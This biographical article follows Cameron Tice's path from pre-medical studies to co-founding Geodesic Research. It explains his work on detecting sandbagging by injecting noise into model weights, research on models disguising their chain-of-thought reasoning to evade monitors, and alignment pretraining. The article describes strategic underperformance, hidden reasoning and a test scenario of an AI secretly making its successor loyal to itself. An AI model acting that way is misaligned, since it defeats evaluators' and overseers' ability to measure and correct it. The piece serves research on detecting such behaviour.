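# Cameron Tice: career path to co-founding Geodesic Research

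## How did Cameron Tice move from pre-medical studies to AI safety?

Cameron Tice is an American AI safety researcher who came to the field from biomedical sciences and psychiatry. As late as November 2023, he was planning to become a doctor. In July 2025, he and Puria Radmard founded Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, England. Geodesic listed both men as co-directors in a funding application on Manifund, a website for charitable grants.

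AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it now concerns large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A model's weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it learns. Training adjusts them gradually to improve the model's predictions.

Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In midtraining, which is shorter, it continues to learn from documents that the developer has selected or generated for the purpose. At this point the model can continue a passage, but it is not yet an assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into one by first training it on example answers and then applying reinforcement learning (RL), which scores the model's attempts and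 strengthens behaviour that scores well. Geodesic Research now works mostly on midtraining and early post-training, before the long RL runs begin.

Tice's first project in AI safety was about sandbagging, which is strategic underperformance on a capability evaluation. Either the developer or the model itself can cause it. Developers and regulators use capability evaluations to try to measure what a model can do, and they judge its risks from the results. These tests are only informative if the model performs as well as it can. Capability is separate from alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and behave in the ways its developers intend. Misalignment is the failure to do this.

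### Auburn University

The published record of Tice's undergraduate years contains nothing about AI. He majored in biomedical sciences on the pre-medical track at Auburn University in Alabama, with a minor in psychology. According to Auburn University's *2024 Honors Convocation* (2024), a list of that year's prize-winning graduates, he worked as a patient sitter at East Alabama Medical Center and then at Elmore Community Hospital with patients in hospice or detoxification care. He also founded Generation Action, a campus group concerned with students' reproductive health.

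Tice studied teenagers who had been through the courts, working in Auburn's Juvenile Delinquency Lab with Kelli Thompson of the psychology department. Auburn University said in 2023 that their project, "Understanding the Physical and Mental Health Outcomes of Court-Involved Youth", dealt with how clinicians assess and treat these teenagers and with their health after rehabilitation. Tice was particularly interested in the effects of substance use and family structure. An Auburn undergraduate research fellowship paid for his main work in the lab. He and Thompson also pressed for policy changes to improve treatment for incarcerated youth in Alabama.

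In the spring of 2023, his junior year, this work won him a Goldwater Scholarship, which went to 413 US students that year. The award pays up to $7,500 a year towards undergraduate costs and is for students who intend to make a career in mathematics, the natural sciences or engineering, so it recognised him as a future researcher as well as a future doctor. By that November he had also spent a summer in Eugene, Oregon, as an intern through the National Institute on Drug Abuse, the US federal agency for research on drug use. There he began studying people recovering from addiction after prison and community-led support for them.

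Auburn's notices list no published papers from any of this work, and none has turned up elsewhere. The notices are good evidence of what he worked on and how highly the university rated him, but they don't include any findings.

### The Marshall Scholarship and the plan for medicine

Tice still planned to go to medical school in November 2023, when he became a finalist for the Marshall Scholarship, which pays for young Americans to take a degree in the United Kingdom. In a statement that Auburn University published, he said he would keep working hard "through my master's degree, medical schooling and future career as a physician-scientist". Paul Harris, the political scientist who chaired the campus interview committee, also described the Cambridge degree as preparation for medical school.

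Tice interviewed for a Marshall Scholarship at the British Consulate in Atlanta on 16 November and won it. *British Government announces winners of 2024 Marshall Scholarships* includes him in the official list, and Auburn University's article *Auburn’s Marshall Scholarship winner working to find solutions* is dated 11 December 2023. Auburn had three Marshall Scholars before him.

Marshall Scholarships' *Cameron Tice*, a short profile from before his graduation, gives the fullest statement of his original plan. He would take an MPhil, in his case a one-year research master's, in medical science (psychiatry) at the University of Cambridge, where he would study social decision-making in patients with cocaine use disorder. He then intended to become a research physician who treated people with addictions and learned from them. The plan followed directly from what he was already doing, which included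 volunteer research on recovery housing, shared homes for people coming off drugs or alcohol.

He graduated summa cum laude in 2024, with a Dean's Medal and one of the two Comer Medals that Auburn's College of Sciences and Mathematics gave that year. According to his entry in the convocation list, he hoped for a career improving other people's lives through research. The entry no longer mentions medical school, but this is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, since he was due to spend a year in Cambridge before he could start medical school, and the writer may have been short of space.

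### What the MPhil became

Tice's degree at Cambridge stayed in psychiatry, but his project changed. His university profile lists him as an MPhil student under Karen Ersche, completing a thesis on "Automating the Computational Modelling of Behaviour using LLMs". Geodesic later described the degree as automated research for computational psychiatry.

Computational psychiatry describes behaviour, healthy or disordered, with mathematical models. In a typical experiment a volunteer chooses again and again between two options that pay out with different odds. The researcher supposes that the volunteer keeps a running estimate, V, of what an option is worth, and revises it after each payout, r, by a simple rule:

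new V = old V + α × (r − old V)

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far a single result shifts the estimate. Someone who values an option at 0.5, receives a payout of 1 and has a learning rate of 0.2 will value it at 0.6 next time. By finding the α that best fits each person's choices, researchers can study whether, for example, people with an addiction learn from losses more slowly than others do. Much of the work is thinking up rival rules, coding each one and comparing how well they fit the data, which an LLM might take over.

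It is unclear which parts of it Tice automated, how well the automation worked, or whether the patients with cocaine use disorder remained part of the project. No public copy of the thesis has turned up, nor any paper drawn from it. The planned and actual topics overlap, since a study of social decision-making is a natural place to use models like the one above. The new thesis may therefore have grown out of the old plan, or it may equally have replaced it.

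According to the same profile, he would go into AI safety research full-time after graduating, "over concerns of existential risks from advanced AI systems". An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole long-run future. The only publication listed on the profile is a December 2024 preprint on sandbagging, so the current text dates from that month or later. By then he had given up or at least postponed medical school.

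### The hackathon of June 2024

Tice began moving towards AI safety before he reached Cambridge. On the last weekend of June 2024, he took part in the Deception Detection Hackathon, a contest in which teams had a weekend to produce research on how to stop AI systems from deceiving the people who oversee them. The organisers were Apart Research, which works remotely and brings newcomers into AI safety, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. An Apart post from earlier that month, *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint* (2024), advertised the running time as 4 p.m. on 28 June to 3 a.m. on 1 July (UTC).

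The event had 189 participants, some online and some at several sites, and 21 final entries, according to Apart's report, *Finding Deception in Language Models*. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, opened it with a talk on two ways of testing for deception: white-box methods, which look inside the model, and black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. The entries fell into roughly the same two groups. Tice's team, with Philipp Alexander Kreer, Fedor Ryzhenkov, Nathan Helm-Burger and Prithviraj Singh Shahani, added random noise to models' weights to expose sandbagging. Another team looked for sandbagging by scanning the internal activity of a Llama 3 model. The third-placed team could not see inside its model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and compared response times and lengths across 1,200 answers to see whether deceptive ones stood out.

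Apart's report lists Tice's project first among the eight best, and Ryzhenkov wrote in it about winning. Tice, labelled "Recent Biology Graduate" in the report, wrote that the hackathon was "my first opportunity leading a research project in the field of AI ...". In about 40 hours he had put together a team, tested an idea and presented the findings to researchers, and he hoped the weekend had been a launch pad "for my career shift".

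Tice wrote that last phrase after the event, so it may reflect some hindsight, but it suggests he already had the shift in mind and the hackathon gave him a way to start. If so, his plans changed between November 2023, when he was still speaking of medical school, and the summer of 2024. The word "leading" could also mean that he had some earlier, smaller involvement in the field, though there is no public record of any.

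### From a weekend project to a fellowship

Apart Research uses its hackathons to find people. According to its November 2025 fundraising post, anyone can enter a weekend event without leaving a job or a degree, and staff then choose whom to support further based on the research produced there. The chosen teams spend four to six weeks in the Studio turning their hackathon idea into a research proposal. The best of those teams then spend four to six months in the Fellowship turning the proposal into a conference paper. Participants get mentoring and free computing time. Apart deliberately drops people between stages so that it can focus on the projects that look strongest.

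Few of Apart's hackathon participants become fellows. By November 2025, Apart had counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons and 105 fellows, or roughly one fellow for every 48 participants. It had also counted 485 research reports, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 placements in jobs at other organisations.

Until Apart added the Studio in late 2024, the Fellowship came straight after the hackathon, so that was the path open to Tice's team that summer. Tice, Kreer and colleagues presented a first version of their project, *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. By then, three more authors had joined the original five, including Jacob Haimes, who had spoken at the hackathon as an Apart fellow. A year later, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) published a longer version, *Noise Injection Reveals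 Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, at the main conference. It was a quick start for someone who had never led an AI safety project, and the work ran alongside a master's degree in another subject.

Apart gives itself a large share of the credit. In its fundraising post, it reports Tice as saying that his life changed the moment he applied for an Apart hackathon. The remark may well be sincere, and it fits the dates, since the hackathon led to the paper that was the main item on his record when he looked for work in the field. But Apart was asking for donations of $1,000 to $100,000, and it paraphrases Tice instead of quoting him and presents him as one of a few success stories from a pool of thousands. It also names him as the sole founder of Geodesic, leaving out Radmard. Tice's 2024 account is better evidence because he wrote it himself, close to the event, though Apart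 published that as well.

Neither remark explains why he chose AI safety over medicine. The only stated reason is the half-sentence about existential risk on his Cambridge profile, which is written in the third person. No fuller account by him has turned up in a forum post, podcast or talk. It is not known what persuaded him that the risk was serious, or whether he weighed it against the work on addiction he was leaving.

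### Research manager at ERA

Between the hackathon and full-time research, Tice held one more post, at ERA. Nandini Shiralkar founded the organisation in 2021, while she was an engineering student at Cambridge, and it has run a research fellowship every summer since. The early programmes covered nuclear security and extreme climate change as well as AI, but in 2024 ERA narrowed its focus to AI safety and governance. Fellows receive funding, an expert mentor and a research manager who helps keep their projects moving.

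Tice was one of these managers, and ERA's *Careers* gives his title as Technical AI Governance Research Manager. Technical AI governance is the engineering side of regulation, such as ways to check that a data centre is complying with an agreement on AI. ERA now lists him among its previous research managers but gives no dates for the post. Geodesic's Manifund application also refers to the post in the past, and it describes computing time in the first quarter of 2026 as still to come, so he had probably left by the end of 2025.

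Tice wrote that managing research at ERA allowed him "to move from targeting fellowships to full-time roles within AI Safety" and taught him how to "unblock" projects in many parts of the field. His comment appears on a page meant to attract applicants, which is a reason to discount the praise but not the career detail. Geodesic also gained one of its first staff members, Kyle O'Brien, through the ERA fellowship. O'Brien had worked at Microsoft and at the research group EleutherAI, and he went on to lead Geodesic's research on alignment pretraining.

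## What did Tice's first AI safety paper show?

Tice's first AI safety paper, which grew out of the hackathon, describes a simple test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The tester adds small random numbers to a model's weights, which is called noise injection, and checks how its scores change. A model performing at full ability should score lower, because the noise damages what it has learned. A sandbagging model may score higher, if the noise disrupts the sandbagging more than it damages the model's underlying ability. Tice and colleagues saw such gains in several kinds of sandbagging models. Other researchers have since seen them in models told to underperform, but the gains were small or missing in models trained to do so.

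*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) warns that if a model hides a dangerous ability, its developer could release it with fewer safeguards than it needs. A strong model that holds back and a weak model that is trying can both score 40%, so the score alone doesn't reveal the hidden ability.

The test is based on the idea that to sandbag, or answer wrongly on purpose, a model needs a mechanism that suppresses the right answer as well as the ability to produce it. In the abstract of an early version, Tice and colleagues suggested that this added complexity may make underperformance less stable than the ability itself, so random damage would tend to disrupt it first. In the final version, they still call this explanation only likely.

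### Measuring the effect of noise

The tester starts by running a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, on the unaltered model. This gives the baseline score, b. The tester then changes every weight by its own random amount:

new weight = old weight + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

N(0, σ²) is the normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero, and random numbers drawn from it are called Gaussian noise. The standard deviation, σ, sets how large the changes tend to be, with about 68% of the numbers falling between −σ and +σ. The tester reruns the benchmark on the altered model, then restores the original weights and repeats the process with a different σ.

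Tice and colleagues raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, which makes 100 levels of noise, and ran five trials. They took the best score with noise, m, and divided it by the baseline to get an improvement ratio:

φ = m / b

For example, they tested Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral AI, on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers dozens of school, university and professional subjects. The standard model had a ratio of 1.055, so its best score with noise was 5.5% above its baseline. When the model was sandbagging, the ratio was 1.521, so a baseline score of 40% would have risen to about 61% at best.

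Because m is the best of many scores, luck alone will often push it slightly above b, so a standard model can have a ratio above 1 without sandbagging. The ratio also can't exceed 1/b, because no score can exceed 100%. When b is low, noise can raise the score without restoring any ability. Suppose a sandbagging model gets 10% on questions with four options. Noise that destroyed its abilities would leave it answering at random and scoring about 25%, for a ratio of 2.5. This would still expose the sandbagging, since a model that couldn't do the task would have scored about 25% from the start, but it wouldn't show the tester how capable the model is.

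### Results

Tice and colleagues tried the test in three settings. In one, they told the model in its prompt to underperform. In another, they used password-locked models, which had been given extra training to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. In the last, the model underperformed without being told to.

Besides MMLU, they used two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and WMDP. ARC is a set of school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, which is the kind of ability a developer would most want to know about. Nathan Helm-Burger, from the hackathon team, was also one of WMDP's many authors.

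They then built a classifier, a program that labels models as sandbagging or standard based on how they respond to noise. It was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a simpler linear classifier. That is a good result on a test set, but the classifier would be less useful in practice if sandbagging were rare. Suppose one model in 100 sandbags and the classifier makes errors at the same rate on both kinds. Out of 10,000 models, it would catch about 96 of the 100 sandbaggers and wrongly flag about 376 others, so roughly four out of five alarms would be false.

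The most striking result came from Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, which underperformed without being told to. Of the three settings, this is the closest to what safety researchers fear. The model's ratio was 1.515 when it was sandbagging and 1.075 when it was not. Adding noise raised the sandbagging model's score from 66.6% to 100% on 30 problems. A rise from 93% to 100% would give the lower ratio, so the model may have had no room to improve further when it was not sandbagging.

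Luck with the questions can't explain a perfect score, even on a test of only 30 problems. If each answer had an independent two-in-three chance of being right, a model would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 attempts. The noise is a bigger source of doubt, because Tice and colleagues took only single measurements for their largest models. It is therefore unclear how often a fresh set of random numbers would have the same effect. For some pairs of model and benchmark, the sandbagging and standard versions also differed too little to be told apart by the ratio alone.

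The test also requires access to the model's weights, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* notes in a 2026 review of detection methods. Developers can run it on their own models, and anyone can run it on models with public weights, but outside testers of a private model often can't. The other promising methods also need deeper access than outside evaluators often get, according to *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests AI models.

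### From hackathon entry to main conference

The team presented the work at two NeurIPS workshops in 2024, one on safe and trustworthy AI agents and the other, SoLaR, on socially responsible language modelling. Jacob Haimes, Teun van der Weij and Felix Hofstätter had joined as authors since the hackathon. Van der Weij was the lead author of the paper that defined sandbagging for AI evaluations, and he and Hofstätter also published a comparison of ways to draw out hidden capabilities in 2025.

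The same eight authors posted a preprint under the current title in December 2024. Fabien Roger and Clement Neo joined them for the final version at the main conference in 2025. Roger had co-written a 2024 study of password-locked models. The final paper lists Tice at both Apart and Geodesic Research, which did not exist when the preprint came out.

Tice and his co-authors were confident about the method throughout. In the SoLaR abstract, they wrote that leading AI companies and regulators with access to weights could use it immediately. In the final abstract, they called the response to noise a "reliable, model-agnostic signal" of sandbagging. Later tests support the basic effect, but not the claim that it is reliable.

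### Later tests

A participant in ARENA, a training course in technical AI safety, reproduced the main effect for a final project, *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*. The participant told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to do badly on 350 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, then tried ten random patterns of noise at five sizes each. Only some of the patterns raised the score. The sandbagging model usually did badly by guessing without any working, and its score closely followed how often it guessed. Noise may therefore raise scores by making a model worse at following instructions, including the instruction to do badly. That would be enough to explain the gains in models told to underperform, but it would give less reason to expect gains when the underperformance comes from training.

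Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute, tested noise injection on trained models. In their main experiment, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to find out which. The second team classified only one model correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models. It did not use noise injection. The researchers tried that method afterwards, when they already knew which models sandbagged, using a variant that adds noise through small add-on matrices.

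On tasks where the models were sandbagging, the average improvement ratio was 1.094, against 1.038 on tasks where they were not. A model that started at 50% would rise to about 55% in the first case and 52% in the second. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied so much from task to task that Taylor and colleagues judged the method unreliable. It also needed many runs, which is expensive on long tasks. In models they had simply told to sandbag, they typically saw a ratio of about 2, so the original effect appeared in those models. Training on a single correct example worked much better at removing sandbagging and restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the other models too, which led to false alarms.

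Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared noise injection with other ways to recover hidden abilities. They told four models to underperform on three benchmarks. These were the average scores, in per cent, before and after noise:

| Model | MMLU | WMDP | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
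| Mistral-24B | 24.3 → 33.0 | 24.8 → 33.1 | 16.5 → 45.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 → 56.5 | 30.3 → 49.0 | 17.8 → 74.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 → 45.9 | 48.8 → 42.4 | 47.5 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 → 40.7 | 14.5 → 24.7 | 6.5 → 30.3 |

Noise raised the average in 10 of the 12 cases. On Qwen3-32B, it did about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of training on correct examples. But two of the averages for Llama-3.3-70B were close to the 25% expected from random guessing, so those gains may not reflect much recovered knowledge. Results also varied widely across the five trials. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, Llama averaged 30.3%, with a spread of 30 points either way.

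The results were much worse for models trained to underperform. With noise, two password-locked versions of Mistral scored just under 16%, although five worked examples in the prompt raised their scores to 58% and 51%. Two other versions, trained with a different method called circuit-breaking, scored almost zero. Niyigaba and colleagues found that noise recovered little of the hidden ability in these tests, so a tester who relied on it could have concluded that the ability wasn't there.

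*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) challenges the assumption that noise makes a standard model worse. Gan and Isola added random noise to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, with a σ of 0.005, in the middle of the range Tice and colleagues used. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, all 500 random changes lowered the GSM8K score. In the largest, with 32 billion, 64% of the changes matched or beat the original score. A large model could therefore improve under noise without having hidden anything.

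Gan and Isola concluded that sandbagging could not explain their own results. Their strongest evidence was OLMo3-7B Base, which also improved substantially when they picked the best random changes and combined the altered models' answers. Its training data and methods are public, so they could rule out deliberate sandbagging. In another model, much of the gain came from putting answers in the right format, and the rest came from solving problems the model had previously got wrong. Formatting is probably less of an issue on the multiple-choice tests that Tice and colleagues used, but their test for sandbagging would still need a higher threshold for models that improve easily under noise.

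Some of these gains also disappear on new questions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes to each of 18 models, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of GSM8K questions and tested those on another set. Some of the 20 still helped in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth did. The improvement ratio can have the same problem, because it takes the best score from the same questions used to try out the noise. Niyigaba and colleagues avoided this by choosing the noise level on 400 separate questions before measuring the final scores.

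## How did Geodesic Research begin, and what is Tice's role in it?

Tice and Radmard were working together before they founded Geodesic Research in July 2025. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, had given the pair $210,000 for a research project, and the UK's AI Security Institute had given them $124,660. Geodesic Research listed both grants in its Manifund application but did not describe the projects.

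Their published work from that period is about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Developers can read it for signs of deception or cheating, but this only helps if the model writes down what it is really doing. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues found in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) that penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can lead it to disguise that reasoning. The paper's eleven authors included Tice, Radmard and Edward James Young, who later worked with them at Geodesic. It came out in June 2025, a month before the founding, and NeurIPS accepted it that year.

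Tice also wrote or co-wrote several posts on the same subject on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. In one, he and his co-authors proposed a way to train models to spell out more of their reasoning, to make it easier to monitor. Geodesic's first paper as an organisation was instead about how pretraining data affects alignment.

Geodesic started without its own legal entity. Its fiscal sponsor was Meridian Impact, a community interest company in Cambridge. Community interest companies are British companies that must work for the benefit of a community. A fiscal sponsor receives grants for a new project and usually handles its contracts and accounts, so the founders can start work before registering an organization. The two groups already knew each other, since Hannes Whittingham of Meridian was another author of the June 2025 paper.

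In a 2026 LessWrong post announcing the organisation, Geodesic Research called Meridian its parent, thanked Whittingham and two colleagues for helping it start, and said it was becoming a separate organisation. It is unclear whether the split is complete or what legal form Geodesic takes.

### The team

Radmard was a PhD student in theoretical neuroscience at Cambridge when he and Tice founded Geodesic. He had worked as a machine learning engineer at raft.ai and as a quantitative strategist in private equity at Goldman Sachs. At Geodesic he led the early work on steganography, the hiding of information in text that looks ordinary.

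Young seems to have a similar background. *Edward Young*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, probably describes the same person. Its subject is a doctoral student in engineering who builds computational models of brain function and is moving into AI safety. If this is him, Tice, Radmard and Young all came to the field from modelling brains or behaviour mathematically at the same university. None of them has published an account of how they met.

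Kyle O'Brien brought experience of training models from scratch. At EleutherAI he had led Deep Ignorance, a 2025 project that removed text about dangerous biology from a model's pretraining data to keep the model from learning it. The project gave him good contacts at the AI Security Institute. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used one of the project's models as its baseline, which saved Geodesic most of a training run. Geodesic does not say whether it was Tice who recruited him from ERA.

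Alexandra Narin, a co-founder of the UK AI Forum, runs operations. The founders wanted her to manage the restructuring, recruitment and contracts, which the researchers would otherwise have had to handle.

David Africa, an outside collaborator, co-authored the alignment pretraining paper, and Geodesic describes him as its "research sponsor" at the AI Security Institute. He may have changed jobs since. In September 2026, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) listed him at the institute, while *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) listed him at an organisation called Resolution.

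When Geodesic announced itself, two more researchers, Nathalie Kirch and Nathaniel Mitrani, were about to join, and it was hiring another four. Kirch had also taken part in ERA, and the paper by O'Brien and colleagues lists her under Geodesic. Mitrani had met Radmard at a talk hosted by CAISH, a Cambridge AI safety group.

### What Tice does

The Manifund application, which dates from around the start of 2026, gives Tice's title as "Founder & Co-Director", the same as Radmard's. A paper by O'Brien and colleagues still lists him at Geodesic in September 2026, but it gives no job titles, so it doesn't show whether he was still a director.

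The application doesn't make clear how the two directors divide the work. It credits Radmard with the steganography research and O'Brien with leading the alignment pretraining agenda, but its entry for Tice covers only what he did before Geodesic. Part of the money was to let Radmard pause his PhD and join full-time. Tice had already finished his degree, so he was probably the only full-time director until then.

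The papers' author lists provide a little more evidence about Tice's role. He is listed first on the alignment pretraining paper, and he and Radmard both have asterisks by their names, which usually indicate equal contribution. O'Brien is listed last, as the person who directed the research often is, which would fit his role as leader of the agenda. All three are contacts for the paper. On the September 2026 paper, O'Brien is listed first and Tice fifth of seven.

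Young has written much of what Geodesic has published about its recent research. He drafted *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 post that uses simple mathematics to explore how a model's starting tendencies affect what it learns in RL. The post does not mention Tice, though its acknowledgements list Radmard, Kirch and Narin for their comments. Tice may have moved from leading papers to running the organisation, as directors often do, but author lists and acknowledgements are weak evidence for that. He could equally be leading a project that Geodesic has not published yet.

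### Money and computing power

Geodesic has relied on a few funders. Two of them, the AI Security Institute and Open Philanthropy, had backed Tice and Radmard before Geodesic existed. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $210,000 | Project grant to Tice and Radmard before the founding | Received |
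| AI Security Institute | $124,660 | Project grant to Tice and Radmard before the founding | Received |
| AI Security Institute | About $500,000 in computing time | Training runs in early 2026 | Secured |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Not public | Seed money, including for hiring O'Brien and Narin | Received |
| Donors on Manifund | $450,000 requested | Six months of salaries | Outcome unclear |
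| Coefficient Giving | Not public | Computing power and research | Agreed, but not final when announced |

The first three rows come to about $835,000, three-quarters of it from the AI Security Institute, mostly as computing time. This left Geodesic with more computing power than its staff could use. The founders wrote on Manifund that staffing was their bottleneck, and the whole $450,000 was for staff, with about $330,000 for the three researchers and $120,000 to bring in Narin. It was meant to fund them while they confirmed money from larger donors.

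It is unclear how much of the $450,000 they raised. They hired Narin, but Geodesic credits the hire to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and says the fund's support was also crucial for securing longer-term funding.

The longer-term funding was the Coefficient Giving grant. In its announcement, Geodesic said that the grant made its work possible but was still "pending final logistics". No later confirmation was found. Kirch's arrival suggests that the hiring plans went ahead, which would fit with the grant coming through, but other funds could have paid for her position.

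The computing time was measured in hours on Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used to train AI models. Each full training run for the alignment pretraining paper took about 20,000 H100 hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, $500,000 would buy 200,000 hours, or ten such runs. That is a lot of computing for a small non-profit, but each run produced a model with only 6.9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading companies' models. O'Brien later wrote that the team's computing budget at the time limited it to simple models.

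Geodesic has since moved to larger models by training them for less time. O'Brien and colleagues took Nemotron 3 Super, a model that Nvidia had already pretrained, and midtrained it on 600 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. The earlier models had each needed about 550 billion. Nemotron has 120 billion weights but uses only about 12 billion of them for any one token. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the weights in use multiplied by the number of tokens:

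- earlier model: 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10²¹
- Nemotron midtraining: 12 billion × 0.6 billion ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁸

By this rough measure, the midtraining took about one five-hundredth of the computing, on a model with 17 times as many weights. The real saving is smaller, because the later stages of training add more computing and models built like Nemotron are harder to train efficiently. It is still large enough to explain how a group this size can work with a 120-billion-weight model.

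Geodesic also has shared access to Isambard, a British research supercomputer with about 5,000 Nvidia GH200 chips in total. The team planned to add its own cluster, and O'Brien has written that he was negotiating for computing power. He was unsure whether a contract with a European data centre would be riskier than one with an American centre if Geodesic later wanted access to companies' private models.

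### Working from outside the large companies

Geodesic's plan for its research to do good depends on the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The founders focus on scenarios in which very powerful AI arrives soon, because a few companies would then have most of the influence over how it turns out. They therefore look for simple methods that need a lot of data and computing but little redesign, so that a company could add them to its existing training.

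The founders say they considered working at one of those companies but decided they would make more difference outside. They can publish their methods in full and release their models and data, which helps researchers both inside and outside the companies. They also have no commercial stake in any particular method.

The September 2026 paper offers some support for this last point. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their new midtraining method did no better than an existing technique that only changes the prompt during training, an awkward result for an organisation built around earlier stages of training. But more than commercial interests can limit Geodesic's independence. It depends heavily on the AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, and its reputation is tied to the success of alignment pretraining, the approach that made its name.

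The founders concede that working outside the companies is "a genuine challenge". They can't see how the leading models are trained, so they may study methods that the companies have already dropped or improved. Baines and colleagues, most of them at another non-profit, Arcadia Impact, similarly warn that the methods they copied from public sources for their own tests may not match what the companies do.

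O'Brien also reported that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable model, which he uses in his work, had begun to block some requests about making training run faster. He did not yet know how much this would slow him down, but it was the first time he thought such restrictions might materially affect his safety research.

Geodesic tries to make up for the distance with advisers inside the companies: Tomek Korbak at OpenAI, Alex Turner at Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud at Anthropic. Two had worked on closely related ideas. Korbak led a 2023 study of how to build human preferences into pretraining, and Turner wrote in 2025 about self-fulfilling misalignment, the hypothesis that models become misaligned partly because their training text describes AI as misaligned.

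The advisers tell the team which risks worry them and their colleagues, and what sort of experiment would persuade a company to try a method itself. Geodesic says they do this without sharing private information. Geodesic moved from pretraining to midtraining partly because people at the companies said midtraining would be easier to adopt, since a company can midtrain a model it already has.

In the Manifund application, the founders named two ways Geodesic could fail. The first was that their early results might not hold up in larger models and more realistic tests. The evidence so far is mixed. The method that O'Brien and colleagues tested worked on the 120-billion-parameter model they had tuned it for, but it worked less reliably on a smaller model and a larger one.

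The second was that they might fail to coordinate with the companies, which could leave the research out of date or unused. Geodesic now says that leading companies, including Anthropic, use alignment pretraining techniques in their products. That is encouraging for the approach, but it doesn't show that Anthropic adopted it because of Geodesic.

The founders also told donors that Geodesic was the only organisation outside the leading companies that could do safety research on pretraining openly and at scale. This was probably too strong even then, since O'Brien had done such research at EleutherAI. By the time of the announcement, they were calling Geodesic "one of the few" non-profits able to do its kind of work. By September 2026, Baines and colleagues had midtrained models with up to 110 billion weights.

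## What did the alignment pretraining study find, and what followed?

Tice and colleagues found that the text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects how it answers questions about what an AI should do. They trained small models that differed only in that text. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate at which a model chose the misaligned answer from 45% to 9%, and most of the difference remained after post-training. When OpenAI trained a larger model on the same documents and then applied RL, the effect was small on similar questions and disappeared on more realistic tests. Geodesic now studies how to make alignment from pretraining last through RL.

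### Four models with different reading

If a prompt tells a newly pretrained model that it is an AI assistant, the model has to predict what an AI assistant would do. Much of its training data about AI describes AI going wrong, from stories about HAL 9000 and Skynet to technical papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. According to the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, the model may pick up the behaviour described in this data. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a model draws from, before post-training, when prompted to act as a particular character.

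The team compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each. They pretrained each model on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained it on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text. The unfiltered model was trained on ordinary text, including whatever it contained about AI. For the filtered model, the team used a keyword blocklist to remove 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, and replaced what they removed with other documents from the same collection.

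The other two models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI misbehaving, and the other's showed it behaving well. Other LLMs wrote these documents in the form of news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. Each document described an AI facing a situation like one in the test, what it chose to do, and why it rejected the alternative. There were about 2,800 documents of each kind for every situation.

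### What the misalignment score measures

The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The misaligned option always offers the AI something useful for many different goals, such as more resources or protection from shutdown. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which the model picks that option.

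The team asked every question in four wordings and with the options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score exactly 50%. They wrote synthetic documents for only 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503, based on a textbook, tested whether the effect carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered. They also tested the questions on GPT-5.2. It scored under 1% when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI would, so a capable model can easily tell the options apart.

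Random guessing would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% doesn't mean that it would misbehave nearly half the time. It may only mean that the model had little preference. A score of 9% does reflect a clear preference, but only between two actions described to the model. The models were too weak for tests that involved using tools or carrying out long tasks, so the study doesn't show how they would act in those situations.

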